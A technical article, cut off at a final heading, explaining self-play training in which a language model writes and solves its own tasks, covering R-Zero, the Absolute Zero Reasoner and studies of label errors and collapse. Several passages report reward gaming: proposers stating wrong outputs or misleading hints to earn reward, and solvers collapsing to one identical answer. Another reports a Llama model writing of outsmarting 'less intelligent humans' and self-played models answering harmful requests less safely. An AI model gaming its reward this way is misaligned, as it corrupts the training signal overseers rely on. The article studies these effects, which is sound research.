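# Grounding a Language Model's Self-Proposed Tasks in Documents, Tools and Executable Environments

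## Why a model that writes its own training tasks needs an outside check

Proposer-solver self-play trains a language model on tasks it writes itself. The model has two roles: the proposer writes the tasks, and the solver tries to answer them. Both roles can share a single set of weights, or each can have its own copy of the model. Some papers use other names for the roles, such as Challenger and Reasoner.

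Having a model write its own training tasks is appealing because people are slow to write good problems with reliable answers, while a model can produce thousands of candidates in every round of training. But a model can also write a question that has no answer, or get a sound question wrong, and training will use the flawed task anyway. Grounding means tying a task, its answer or its scoring to something outside the model, such as a document or a program that runs code.

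### How the loop runs

The method grew out of a simpler one, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Earlier work on language models got the reward from a reward model, a second network that predicts what human raters would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, replaced the reward model with a verification function. For a maths problem, the function compares the final answer with the known one.

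This takes people out of the scoring but leaves them writing the problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, whose own system checks programming tasks by running them, point out that someone still has to supply each question and its gold answer, the answer that counts as correct when training scores the solver. A proposer takes over the writing. One round of training then goes roughly like this:

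1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks, from a prompt or from some source material.
2. A validity filter discards the tasks that fail a test, for example a test of whether the task has a definite answer.
3. The solver attempts each surviving task several times. Because a language model samples its output at random, the attempts usually differ.
4. A scoring rule gives each attempt 1 or 0. The share of attempts that score 1 is the task's pass rate.
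5. Training shifts the solver towards its high-scoring attempts, and shifts the proposer towards tasks with a useful pass rate. The next round starts from the changed model or models.

(The order varies. A filter that uses the pass rate has to wait for the attempts.)

For step 5 most of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or a close variant. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and computes an advantage for each. If the group's rewards have an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, an answer with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

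$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of the words in an answer, and a negative one lowers it. The older method, PPO, needed a second network about as large as the model to estimate how well an average answer would do. GRPO uses the group's average instead. It also caps the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

Under this formula, if every attempt at a question gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the question. This happens whether the solver always gets the question right or always gets it wrong. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a pass rate $p$, the variance of the rewards is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 1/2$. In self-play, it therefore makes sense to reward the proposer for tasks with a middling pass rate.

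*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a theoretical result from earlier work, which says that the KL divergence between the current solver and an optimal one is at least $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$, where $p$ is the solver's pass rate and $\beta$ is a constant of the training set-up. Because this is only a lower bound, it guarantees some room for learning at a pass rate of one half but doesn't rule out that a much harder question would have taught the solver more.

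*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) is an earlier example of one player setting tasks just beyond another's reach. One version of an agent, "Alice", set a task by acting in a simulated world, and a second version, "Bob", then had to undo or repeat those actions. Alice's reward increased with how much longer Bob took than Alice, which favours the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet do. The simulated world determined whether Bob had succeeded.

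### R-Zero, a loop with nothing outside it

R-Zero has no such world to appeal to. It starts from one base model, makes two copies, and trains them in turn on mathematics. The proposer's prompt asks for a new competition-style problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver, frozen for the moment, answers each question ten times, and the most frequent answer becomes the gold answer. This is a majority label. (The prompt also asks the proposer for a final answer of its own, but the vote decides.) Writing $\hat p$ for the share of the ten answers that match the majority, the proposer's reward is

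$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions that closely resemble others in the same batch.

The updated proposer then writes 8,000 candidate questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and the filter keeps a question only if between 3 and 7 of the answers agree with the majority. On the remaining questions, the solver gets a reward of 1 for matching the majority label and 0 otherwise. This is a self-consistency reward, because it depends on agreement with the model's own other answers and uses no outside reference. Huang and colleagues call $\hat p$ the solver's "empirical accuracy", but it measures agreement, which equals accuracy only when the majority is right.

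A model's most common answer can be wrong. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at counting the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or by 5. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, and 10 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 60. In five attempts, the model doesn't subtract the overlap and gets 70. It gets 60 in two attempts and 50 in one.

The gold answer is now 70. Five of the eight attempts agree with it, and that rate of 0.625 is inside the filter's band, so the question goes into the training set. The five wrong answers of 70 get a reward of 1, and the other three attempts get 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each 70 has an advantage of +0.77 and each correct answer of 60 has an advantage of −1.29. With the true gold answer, the correct attempts would have had +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. The update therefore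 trains the solver toward the wrong answer on this question. The proposer also gets a higher reward, 0.75 instead of the 0.5 it would have received if the pass rate had been computed from the true answer (2 in 8).

If all eight attempts had made the same mistake, they would have agreed completely and the filter would have discarded the question. So R-Zero's filter removes questions on which the solver makes the same mistake every time, but keeps those on which it makes that mistake about half the time. It also discards every question on which eight or more of the ten answers agree, and those probably have the most trustworthy labels, since agreement between a model's answers tends to go with correctness. Targeting middling agreement therefore steers the system towards the questions where a vote is least informative.

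### Label accuracy over the rounds

Huang and colleagues checked the majority labels for 200 questions from each of the first three rounds against answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The labels matched GPT-4o's answers 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A second count, with Google's Gemini as the judge, gave lower accuracy, and lower still for a variant in which one model played both roles. Each round adds 15 steps of solver training. All the figures are for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that averaged about 42.6 on the maths benchmarks before any self-play.

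| | Step 15 | Step 30 | Step 45 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, GPT-4o as judge (%) | 79.0 | 69.0 | 63.0 | – |
| Correct labels, Gemini as judge (%) | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |
| Correct labels, one model in both roles (%) | 63.4 | 46.6 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| Maths average, two models | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.12 | 46.52 |
| Maths average, one model in both roles | 47.31 | 46.95 | 45.57 | 43.89 |

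The proposer is rewarded for harder questions, and its questions did get harder. The solver from step 15 scored 59% against GPT-4o's answers on the first set and 47% on the third. The absolute level of label accuracy is less certain than the trend. The two judges differ by 14 points at step 45, so they cannot both be right. Some of the labels counted as wrong probably belong to badly posed questions, which have no right answer.

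The solver does surprisingly well on such labels. It gained about six points on the maths benchmarks even though between a third and a half of its gold answers were wrong, and it began to decline only after step 45. No particular error rate seems to trigger the decline. Huang and colleagues report that a 0.6-billion-parameter model started to get worse when about 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were correct. They suspect that part of the harm comes from a loss of diversity or a build-up of the model's own biases.

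### When wrong labels cancel and when they add up

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), one of whom is R-Zero's first author, offer an explanation for the puzzle in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A training step adds up the contributions of a whole batch of questions, 256 in their main runs, and applies the sum to parameters that all the questions share. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. One wrong label therefore has little effect by itself, and the effect of many depends on whether their errors point the same way. If they do not, the sum of the errors grows only with the square root of the batch size, while the signal from correct answers grows in proportion to batch size.

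One test of this compared two updates computed from the same sampled answers, one using majority labels and the other using the true answers. After a correction for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within error, on all five models. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority-label update raised the expected true score on 82% of the 76 questions where the majority was wrong. Flipping up to 30% of the true labels at random preserved the update's direction, but flipping the same share by a single rule that selected the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones destroyed it.

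This is reassuring about majority labels, but they should still fail when the solver's errors push training in the same direction. Forgetting the overlap in one odd counting problem does the solver little harm, but forgetting it in every such problem would produce errors of this kind. A proposer could easily make such problems more common. If questions of the "divisible by 2 or by 5" type reliably split the solver five to three, they earn a good reward, and training will favour more of them. R-Zero's repetition penalty is based on overlapping wording within a batch, so it would miss the same trap in different words. Wilson and colleagues used an existing set of maths problems with reference answers, so their results do not cover a proposer that adapts to the solver's weaknesses. Even on those problems, the two updates matched only step by step, and the run on true answers still finished ahead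 on held-out questions.

Accuracy can collapse in longer runs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on majority votes over 32 attempts per question. On two of their three training sets, it matched the peak scores of a model trained on true answers. On the largest, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy on held-out tests rose, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed as the self-assigned reward rose sharply. By then the model was producing near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question, since giving one identical answer to everything maximises a reward for agreement.

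*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses two science problems to show the end state of majority-vote training. One is about a sucrose solution (answer: 68.4 grams), and the other is about the maximum speed of a wheel under friction (answer: $\tau_0/k$). After 846 training steps, the model reached the correct answer to both problems in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer to each. It received full reward because every other attempt also gave 0.

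This kind of collapse seems to be a collective effect across problems, which fits Wilson and colleagues' findings on errors with a shared direction. In the experiments in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), removing the component of the update shared across problems prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse. Collapse also worsened with larger training sets, which is a problem for a method valued for its unlimited supply of questions.

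### Three separate problems

It helps to keep apart three things that can go wrong, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Some tasks are false or unanswerable. A proposer might ask for the area of a triangle with sides 2, 3 and 7, which cannot exist. The solver's attempts will still have a most frequent answer, and a vote will make it the gold answer. R-Zero's only protection is a filter that drops questions where fewer than three of ten answers agree, which helps because answers to nonsense questions tend to scatter. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off, the average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.15 to 26.69, and the maths average from 49.07 to 47.35. They attribute the drop partly to ambiguous and ill-posed questions. But the filter also removes valid questions that are too easy or too hard, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came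 from flawed ones.

Errors can also compound, even when the questions are sound, because the solver trained on one round's labels votes on the labels for the next. Shafayat and colleagues used only existing maths problems, with no proposer, and their model still collapsed. In self-play, errors build up in the questions as well as the answers. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) call this "hallucination amplification" in *SPICE*, which takes its questions and answers from documents.

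The third problem is that when the proposer and solver come from the same base model, the proposer has no information that the solver lacks. Liu and colleagues call this information symmetry and argue that it leads to simpler and more repetitive tasks. It would remain a problem even if every question were sound and every label correct. The proposer can still find questions on which the solver's reasoning is inconsistent, and R-Zero's early gains suggest that this helps. But it cannot write a question about a fact that neither model has learned. The natural remedy is to create information asymmetry by giving the proposer some material, such as a document, and withholding it from the solver.

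### Four jobs for an outside source

Calling a training system "grounded" is imprecise because an outside source can take over four different functions in the training loop, and few sources take over all four.

- It can supply the subject matter. R-Zero's questions come out of the model's own parameters. A document or a piece of working software gives the proposer something else to ask about.
- It can fix the gold answer, where R-Zero relies on a vote. A passage of text can contain the answer, or a program can compute it.
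- It can filter tasks, by testing whether a proposed task is well formed and possible before the solver trains on it.
- It can score attempts. If the task has a single short answer, comparing it with the gold answer is trivial. Other tasks have no single gold answer. Two correct proofs of a theorem may share hardly a line, and then the source has to judge each attempt directly.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, draws a coarser version of this distinction, between the evidence used for rewards and the origin of the tasks. The finer division is useful because the jobs have different effects. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that the filter on tasks and the reward on answers affect the stability of self-play to quite different degrees.

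The jobs also don't correspond one-to-one with the three problems. An independent gold answer keeps the solver's mistakes from becoming its next labels, but even with perfect answers, the proposer can keep writing variations of tasks the solver already does well. New subject matter helps reduce this repetition, but doesn't by itself prevent the proposer from misreading a document and asking a question that the text cannot answer.

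### What filtering can cost

A check that rejects bad tasks will usually reject some good ones, and it may confine the whole process to the kind of task it is able to check. The relevant property here is open-endedness, roughly the capacity to keep producing things that are both new and learnable. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it formally. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be training tasks. An observer studies the first $t$ of them and then tries to predict artifact number $T$, with an error of $\ell(t,T)$. The system is novel if, however much the observer has already studied, something less predictable always lies further ahead:

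$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if studying more of the sequence always improves the prediction:

$$\forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system satisfies both conditions, novelty and learnability. Hughes and colleagues illustrate the definition with a television. If it shows random noise, the observer soon learns that the noise is uniform, and nothing after that is new. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, the novelty continues, but past channels don't help predict the next one, so the system is not learnable. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on who is watching and for how long. AdA, an agent trained on some 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, counts as open-ended for about a month, after which novelty began to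 level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits in the richness of the task space and the size of the agent's network.

A validity filter affects both halves of the definition. It helps learnability by removing garbled and contradictory tasks, which nobody could learn from. But it can also shrink the space from which new tasks come. A filter that requires a single numerical answer excludes every request for an explanation or a design, and true statements that the checker cannot confirm are removed along with false ones. R-Zero's band excludes any question on which the solver's answers vary widely, and some of those will be valid questions that are too hard for now.

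The narrowing caused by the filter may be worthwhile. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, which learned Go partly by playing against itself, as open-ended. They credit the rules of the game with making the search for new strategies tractable, though the same rules also limited AlphaGo to Go. Removing the filter does not by itself make a system open-ended. By their definition, a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer able to model that dataset, so a proposer that can draw only on its own training is limited from the start.

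## Absolute Zero Reasoner: programming tasks checked by running them

In the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), which Zhao and colleagues built, the proposer writes small Python programs, and a Python interpreter computes the gold answers, filters the proposed tasks and scores the solver's attempts. The subject matter still comes from the model, which invents the programs. The proposer and solver share a single set of weights.

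### One program, three kinds of task

Every task comes from a triplet $(p, i, o)$: a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input, so that $o = p(i)$. The solver sees part of the triplet and has to supply the rest. Take this program:

```python
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total -= 1
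    return total
```

It adds the even numbers in a list and subtracts 1 for each odd number. For the input [3, 4, 7, 10], the running total goes −1, 3, 2, 12, so the output is 12.

In a deduction task, the proposer writes the program and the input, and the interpreter runs the program on that input to get the output. The solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output, 12, by working through the code in words. A solver that subtracts the odd numbers themselves, instead of 1 for each, gets 4, which is wrong.

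In abduction, the solver instead gets the program and the output 12, and has to find an input that produces it. The interpreter checks the answer by running the program on the solver's input and confirming that the output is 12. Comparing the solver's input with the proposer's original would reject correct answers, because many inputs produce 12, including [12] and [5, 6, 7, 8].

Induction asks for the program itself. The proposer gets an existing program, and writes ten inputs for it and a short message to help the solver. The interpreter computes the ten outputs. The solver then sees the message and half of the pairs, perhaps these five:

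- [2, 4] gives 6
- [1, 6] gives 5
- [] gives 0
- [1, 1] gives −2
- [8] gives 8

The solver's program must also give the right outputs for the five hidden inputs. Without hidden pairs, the solver could pass with a program that just lists the five known answers. The solver is given the message because infinitely many functions fit any five pairs.

### The filter and its two runs

A proposed program and input go through three checks. The interpreter first runs the program on the input, and the proposal fails if this raises an error or returns nothing. Otherwise, the result becomes the $o$ of the triplet.

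The second check rejects programs that use certain packages, which are libraries of ready-made Python code. Some of these, such as `subprocess`, which starts other programs, could damage the machine that runs the training. Others, such as `random`, `time` and `datetime`, would make outputs unpredictable. The list also includes `hashlib`, `threading` and parts of `os` and `sys`.

The third check is that the program is deterministic, which Zhao and colleagues define as giving the same output however often it runs. A program whose output varies has no single gold answer, so the interpreter runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. Zhao and colleagues chose two runs to save computation.

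Comparing the outputs of two runs misses some random programs. A program that picks uniformly among $k$ outputs passes with probability $1/k$, so a coin flip passes half the time. With $j$ runs the probability would be $1/k^{\,j-1}$, so a third run would cut the coin flip's chance to a quarter. Programs that are only occasionally random pass far more often. One that returns its usual output 99% of the time, and a single other output otherwise, passes with probability $0.99^2 + 0.01^2$, or about 98%. Such programs do little harm, because the recorded output is nearly always the usual one.

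The published code for this check calls the function twice inside one script, so it also misses some programs whose output changes between runs. Python changes how it orders sets of words each time the interpreter starts, then keeps that order until it stops. A program that returns the first word in a set can therefore pass the check but return a different word after a restart. The check also rejects some harmless programs. For example, a function that adds 1 to a stored counter and returns it would give 1 and then 2 in the check, even though its first call after every fresh start would give 1.

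These are small leaks, and the filter as a whole matters a great deal: training collapsed irreversibly when Pu and colleagues removed it.

### Rewards and the store of past tasks

To reward the proposer, the system has the solver try each valid task eight times. If $\bar r$ is the pass rate, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

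Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives its highest reward, 0.875, to a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts. Sampling noise softens this. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$, the average of $1 - \bar r$ is $1 - p$. The rule for unsolved tasks takes away a reward of 1 whenever all eight attempts fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^8$. The proposer's expected reward is therefore

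$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8,$$

which peaks at 0.65 when $p$ is about 0.26. So the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about one time in four, whereas R-Zero's reward peaks at one in two.

The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues then add format penalties, so that a wrong answer in the required format gets −0.5 and a badly formatted answer gets −1. A proposal that fails the filter counts as badly formatted, so the proposer gets −1.

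This penalty makes random programs a poor bet for the proposer, even though some pass the filter. Take a deduction task built on the program with $k$ equally likely outputs. It passes with probability $1/k$, and then a solver that guesses one of the $k$ outputs matches the recorded one with probability $1/k$, for a proposer's reward of about $1 - 1/k$. Otherwise the proposer gets −1. The expected reward is

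$$\frac{1}{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) - \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) = -\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^2,$$

which is −0.25 for a coin flip and −0.81 for a ten-sided die. Any task that passes reliably earns at least 0. Training should therefore push the proposer away from randomness, and the two-run check doesn't have to catch every case.

The update rule compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of task, giving six averages in all, whereas GRPO compares it with the rewards for other attempts at the same question. A task that the solver always fails can therefore still change the solver, although the proposer gets no reward for it.

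The system stores every valid triplet in a buffer for its type of task, whatever reward the task earned. When the proposer writes a deduction or abduction task, its prompt contains six randomly chosen examples from the buffer and a request for a different task. The programs for induction tasks also come from the buffers. If the proposer writes too few valid tasks to fill a batch, the system fills the remaining places with old ones.

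The buffers start from a single triplet that Zhao and colleagues wrote, whose program returns its input unchanged. Before training begins, the model uses this triplet to write the first 256 or so others. They note that the model did not need the seed program. In another run, they filled the starting buffer with problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Code scores rose faster at first but levelled off at about the same height, while maths scores ended lower.

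### What running the code settles

Execution guarantees that the gold output is what the program produces for that input. In the earlier example about counting the numbers from 1 to 100 divisible by 2 or by 5, a majority vote made 70 the gold answer because most attempts counted the multiples of 10 twice. A program that tests each number in turn returns 60, no matter how many attempts make that mistake. A bug in the program changes the task but doesn't make the gold answer wrong. If the proposer writes a program that adds the two counts without correcting for the overlap, the gold answer is 70, which is correct because the task is only to state what this program returns.

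This guarantee does not cover the text around the program. Zhao and colleagues place no constraint on the message in an induction task. For the program above, suppose the message is "Add the even numbers and subtract the odd ones." This is false, but it fits all five visible pairs because the only odd number in them is 1. If [3, 4, 7, 10] is among the hidden inputs, a solver that follows the message gets 4 instead of 12 and fails. If seven attempts follow the message and one finds the real rule by chance, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875, the same as for an equally hard task with an accurate message.

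Messages can also contain too little information or too much. In one published example, the program replaces each number in a list with another and adds up the results, but the message contains only a request to work out the rule. The task is still well-posed, because the five visible pairs determine all five replacement values once the solver guesses that the function is a sum. In another example, the message describes the program step by step, so the solver only has to translate it into code. The solver miscalculates several outputs and suspects the correct ones of being wrong, but it earns full reward because its final program is right and the interpreter doesn't check the reasoning.

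Comments inside a program can mislead in the same way. The comments in one of the published abduction tasks describe rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list, but the code uses only the list's length, so any list of 20 items produces the published output. Working out the length is a reasonable puzzle, but it isn't the one the comments describe. When Zhao and colleagues removed comments, performance fell significantly. They suspect that comments carry hints that make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. They also found programs whose global variables (values defined outside the function) gave away the answer, but kept these variables because removing them hurt performance too.

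Execution also doesn't establish that a task is worth solving. Zhao and colleagues tried asking the proposer to build new programs out of old ones, expecting the tasks to get harder. The proposer often wrote programs that just returned the old program's output, which is valid but adds nothing. The pass-rate reward removes tasks that are trivial for the solver, but a task that only involves lengthy arithmetic can have the same pass rate as one with an instructive algorithm.

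In exchange for certainty about outputs, the system gives up a good deal of range:

- Random programs are out, and with them most simulations and many practical algorithms. Zhao and colleagues accept that these cover a larger class of behaviour and hope to include them later.
- The banned packages rule out tasks about dates, hashing, parallel processing and control of other programs. The proposer's instructions also forbid reading files, using the network and running for more than ten seconds.
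- Anything that cannot be written as code is out, such as judging an argument or explaining a historical event. Facts about the world, which SPICE takes from documents, fare little better. A program could contain a table of capital cities, but running it would only confirm what the table contains.

The interpreter also does not check how the model behaves outside the programming tasks. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained this way wrote, while devising a task, that the aim was to "outsmart" both intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested the released Qwen models on standard sets of harmful requests and found that all of them responded less safely after self-play.

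### Results, and what "zero data" means

Zhao and colleagues trained several open models for 500 steps and tested them on three programming and six maths benchmarks. The table gives scores before and after training. The combined score is the average of the programming and maths averages. Qwen2.5 is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Coder versions had extra training on code.

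| Starting model | Programming | Maths | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.5 → 58.2 | 28.7 → 41.9 | 42.1 → 50.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

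The Coder models gain 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points as they get larger. All of that growth comes from maths, since the programming gains are 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6. Size makes little difference in the ordinary Qwen2.5 models, which gain 7.0 points at 7 billion parameters and 8.0 at 14 billion. The large maths gains are still striking because the self-play stage trained the models only on programming tasks.

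The baselines are models of the same size that other groups trained by reinforcement learning on problems written or collected by people. The best of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero, used 57,000 examples and has a combined score of 48.6, against 50.4 for the 7B Coder model after self-play. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and AZR reached only 46.8 from that starting point. Among models that started from the Coder version, AZR was well ahead, with 50.4 against 44.3 for the best AceCoder model, which used 22,000 programming problems. The combined score also favours models that are good at both maths and programming. Several models trained on human maths problems beat AZR at maths, the best by nearly 7 points, but did worse at programming.

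Some of the benchmarks are small. The two from AIME, an American school competition, have 30 questions each, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Wingard's *reproducing absolute zero* describes a five-day student replication with a 3-billion-parameter model and a single family of number problems. Accuracy rose by about 10 points, but the model had trouble with the answer format throughout. Wingard points out that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are spurious, so a gain does not by itself show that the tasks taught the model something. Llama's smaller gain is consistent with this, though Llama also gained only slightly more, 4.5 points, from training on human maths problems.

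Zhao and colleagues tested parts of the design on the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, where the full method had a combined score of 46.8. Training on deduction alone lowered the score to 43.3, and leaving out only induction lowered it to 43.8. Replacing the six examples in the proposer's prompt with a fixed prompt also gave 43.8. Leaving the proposer role untrained lowered it less, to 45.4. A varied supply of checked tasks seems to have mattered more than training the proposer to aim at the right difficulty.

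The title's "zero data" refers to the self-play stage. In the abstract of the later conference version, Zhao and colleagues write more carefully that they use no "external human or distillation data", where distillation means learning from another model's outputs. The starting model had already learned to program from a huge amount of human-written text and code. Without that training, it could not have written its first valid triplet. People also designed the three task types, the prompts and the filter.

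### Whether training goes beyond the starting model

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) used the same code to train the 3B and 7B Coder models and tested whether self-play gave them new abilities. It measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, the trained model should score higher than the starting model when $k$ is small, and the starting model should catch up when $k$ is large.

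The trained models did better than the starting models with few attempts and worse with many, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Training seems to have made existing abilities more reliable without much reducing the range of problems the models could solve.

Chae and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that AZR cannot do more than this. The updates only reweight outputs that the model itself produces, so if every correct solution to a problem starts with probability zero, no update can raise it. But a language model gives almost any sequence of words some tiny probability, so this strict version of the argument excludes very little. For solutions that are merely very unlikely, the argument limits the growth of their total probability to a constant factor at each step. That growth can compound, so even a factor of 1.02 would permit a nearly 20,000-fold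 increase over 500 steps. The pass@k curves are better evidence of a ceiling than the theorem, but they come from two fairly small models.

The tasks get harder during training. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction questions from different points in training and had both the starting 7B model and the trained one answer each question eight times. Later questions had lower pass rates and longer answers. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the proposer's programs became more complex and less like the examples in its prompt, although it wasn't explicitly rewarded for either. But when the solver rewrote a program in an induction task, its version was on average slightly simpler than the proposer's, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the proposer often makes code look more convoluted than it needs to be.

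In another sense, though, the model's outputs become less varied. Chae and colleagues tracked entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next word, and found that it fell steeply during training. It stayed higher in the proposer role than in the solver role, and fell less when they left the proposer untrained. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the programs grew more varied, because a model with lower entropy can still write different programs when its prompt contains different examples each time. But the variety then depends more on the buffer those examples come from, whose contents the model also wrote.

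Changing the target difficulty did not help. Chae and colleagues replaced the proposer's reward with one that peaks at a pass rate of one half, as R-Zero's does. Entropy changed in much the same way, and final accuracy was 2% lower.

The choice of topic may matter more than the pass rate. Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *GASP*, argue that many hard tasks are not worth learning from, and that AZR has no way to favour the ones worth learning from. They collected 146 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest programming problems, that the starting model and the models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and AZR had all failed to solve in 100 attempts. Their proposer sees one of these problems and writes an easier variant with a pass rate between 30% and 70%. It then writes a harder version of that variant without seeing the original. The interpreter checks the programs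 as before.

Starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this raised pass@20 on newer LiveCodeBench problems by 2.5% over AZR, and the trained model solved some of the 146 problems that no other method had solved. Jana and colleagues also changed the reward and added a filter against near-duplicates, so the choice of topic may not account for all of the gain. Their system also no longer uses zero data, since people wrote the 146 problems.

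## What happens when the execution filter is removed

In AZR, the Python interpreter both filters tasks and scores answers, so AZR's results cannot show which of the two keeps training stable. Pu and colleagues varied the filter and the rewards separately. On Python tasks, the model learned in every run with the filter, and training collapsed in every run without it, whatever the rewards. They conclude that stability depends more on which tasks enter training than on how answers are rewarded.

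### Seven runs on each of two tasks

The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained for up to 700 steps. As in AZR, a single set of weights both proposes and solves tasks, but the only kind of task is deduction, in which the solver predicts a program's output. Like AZR's, the filter runs each program twice and rejects those that crash or give different outputs. With the filter off, any proposal that the system can parse goes into the training pool.

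The solver was trained with one of two rewards. The first is 1 if the answer matches the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise. The second is a self-consistency reward, in which the solver makes 16 attempts and the reward for each is the share of the 16 that give the same answer. Suppose six attempts give the same wrong answer, four give the right one, and the other six each give a different answer. The rewards are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.0625, and the advantages under GRPO are about +1.09, +0.17 and −1.21, so training reinforces the wrong answer much more than the right one.

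The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's pass rate over eight fresh attempts. This reward also had two versions. One compares the attempts with the interpreter's output, and the other compares them with the output the proposer stated when it wrote the task. In the second version, the proposer can earn a high reward by stating a wrong output, because a solver that traces the program correctly will then fail to match it.

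Pu and colleagues repeated the runs on a matching task in a very small language, to check that the results did not come from some peculiarity of Python. The language has 15 operators and two whole-number variables. A typical expression is ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), MUL(x, y)), which means "if x is greater than y, return x − y, otherwise return x × y". For x = 5 and y = 2 it returns 3. The language did not appear in the model's earlier training, and a valid expression always returns exactly one whole number. The filter runs each expression on all 25 combinations of x and y from −2 to 2 and rejects it if any of them fails. It rejects DIV(x, y), for example, because y can be 0.

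The table gives accuracy after training. "Truth" means that the reward used the interpreter's output.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truth | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Truth | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own stated output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Truth | Truth | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own stated output | Truth | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
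| Truth | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own stated output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

(There is an eighth combination, with the filter on, the solver scored against the truth and the proposer against its own stated output. Pu and colleagues did not run it.)

The Python results are very clear. The same split between filtered and unfiltered runs appeared on tests of input prediction and code generation, which the models had not practised. The small-language results need more care because each score comes from only 150 expressions, with a standard error of about 0.04. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are far too large to be sampling error in the test, but the gains from 0.53 to around 0.61 are not much larger than that error.

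Pu and colleagues report no repeat runs, but *CompassPlay* (2026), which tests a different reward for AZR's proposer, gives a rough idea of how much repeats might differ. It includes three runs of ordinary AZR on a 7-billion-parameter model, whose output-prediction scores had a standard deviation of about half a point. If Pu and colleagues' runs vary that little, the four-point advantage of scoring against the truth (0.71 against 0.67) is probably real.

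### Two routes to collapse

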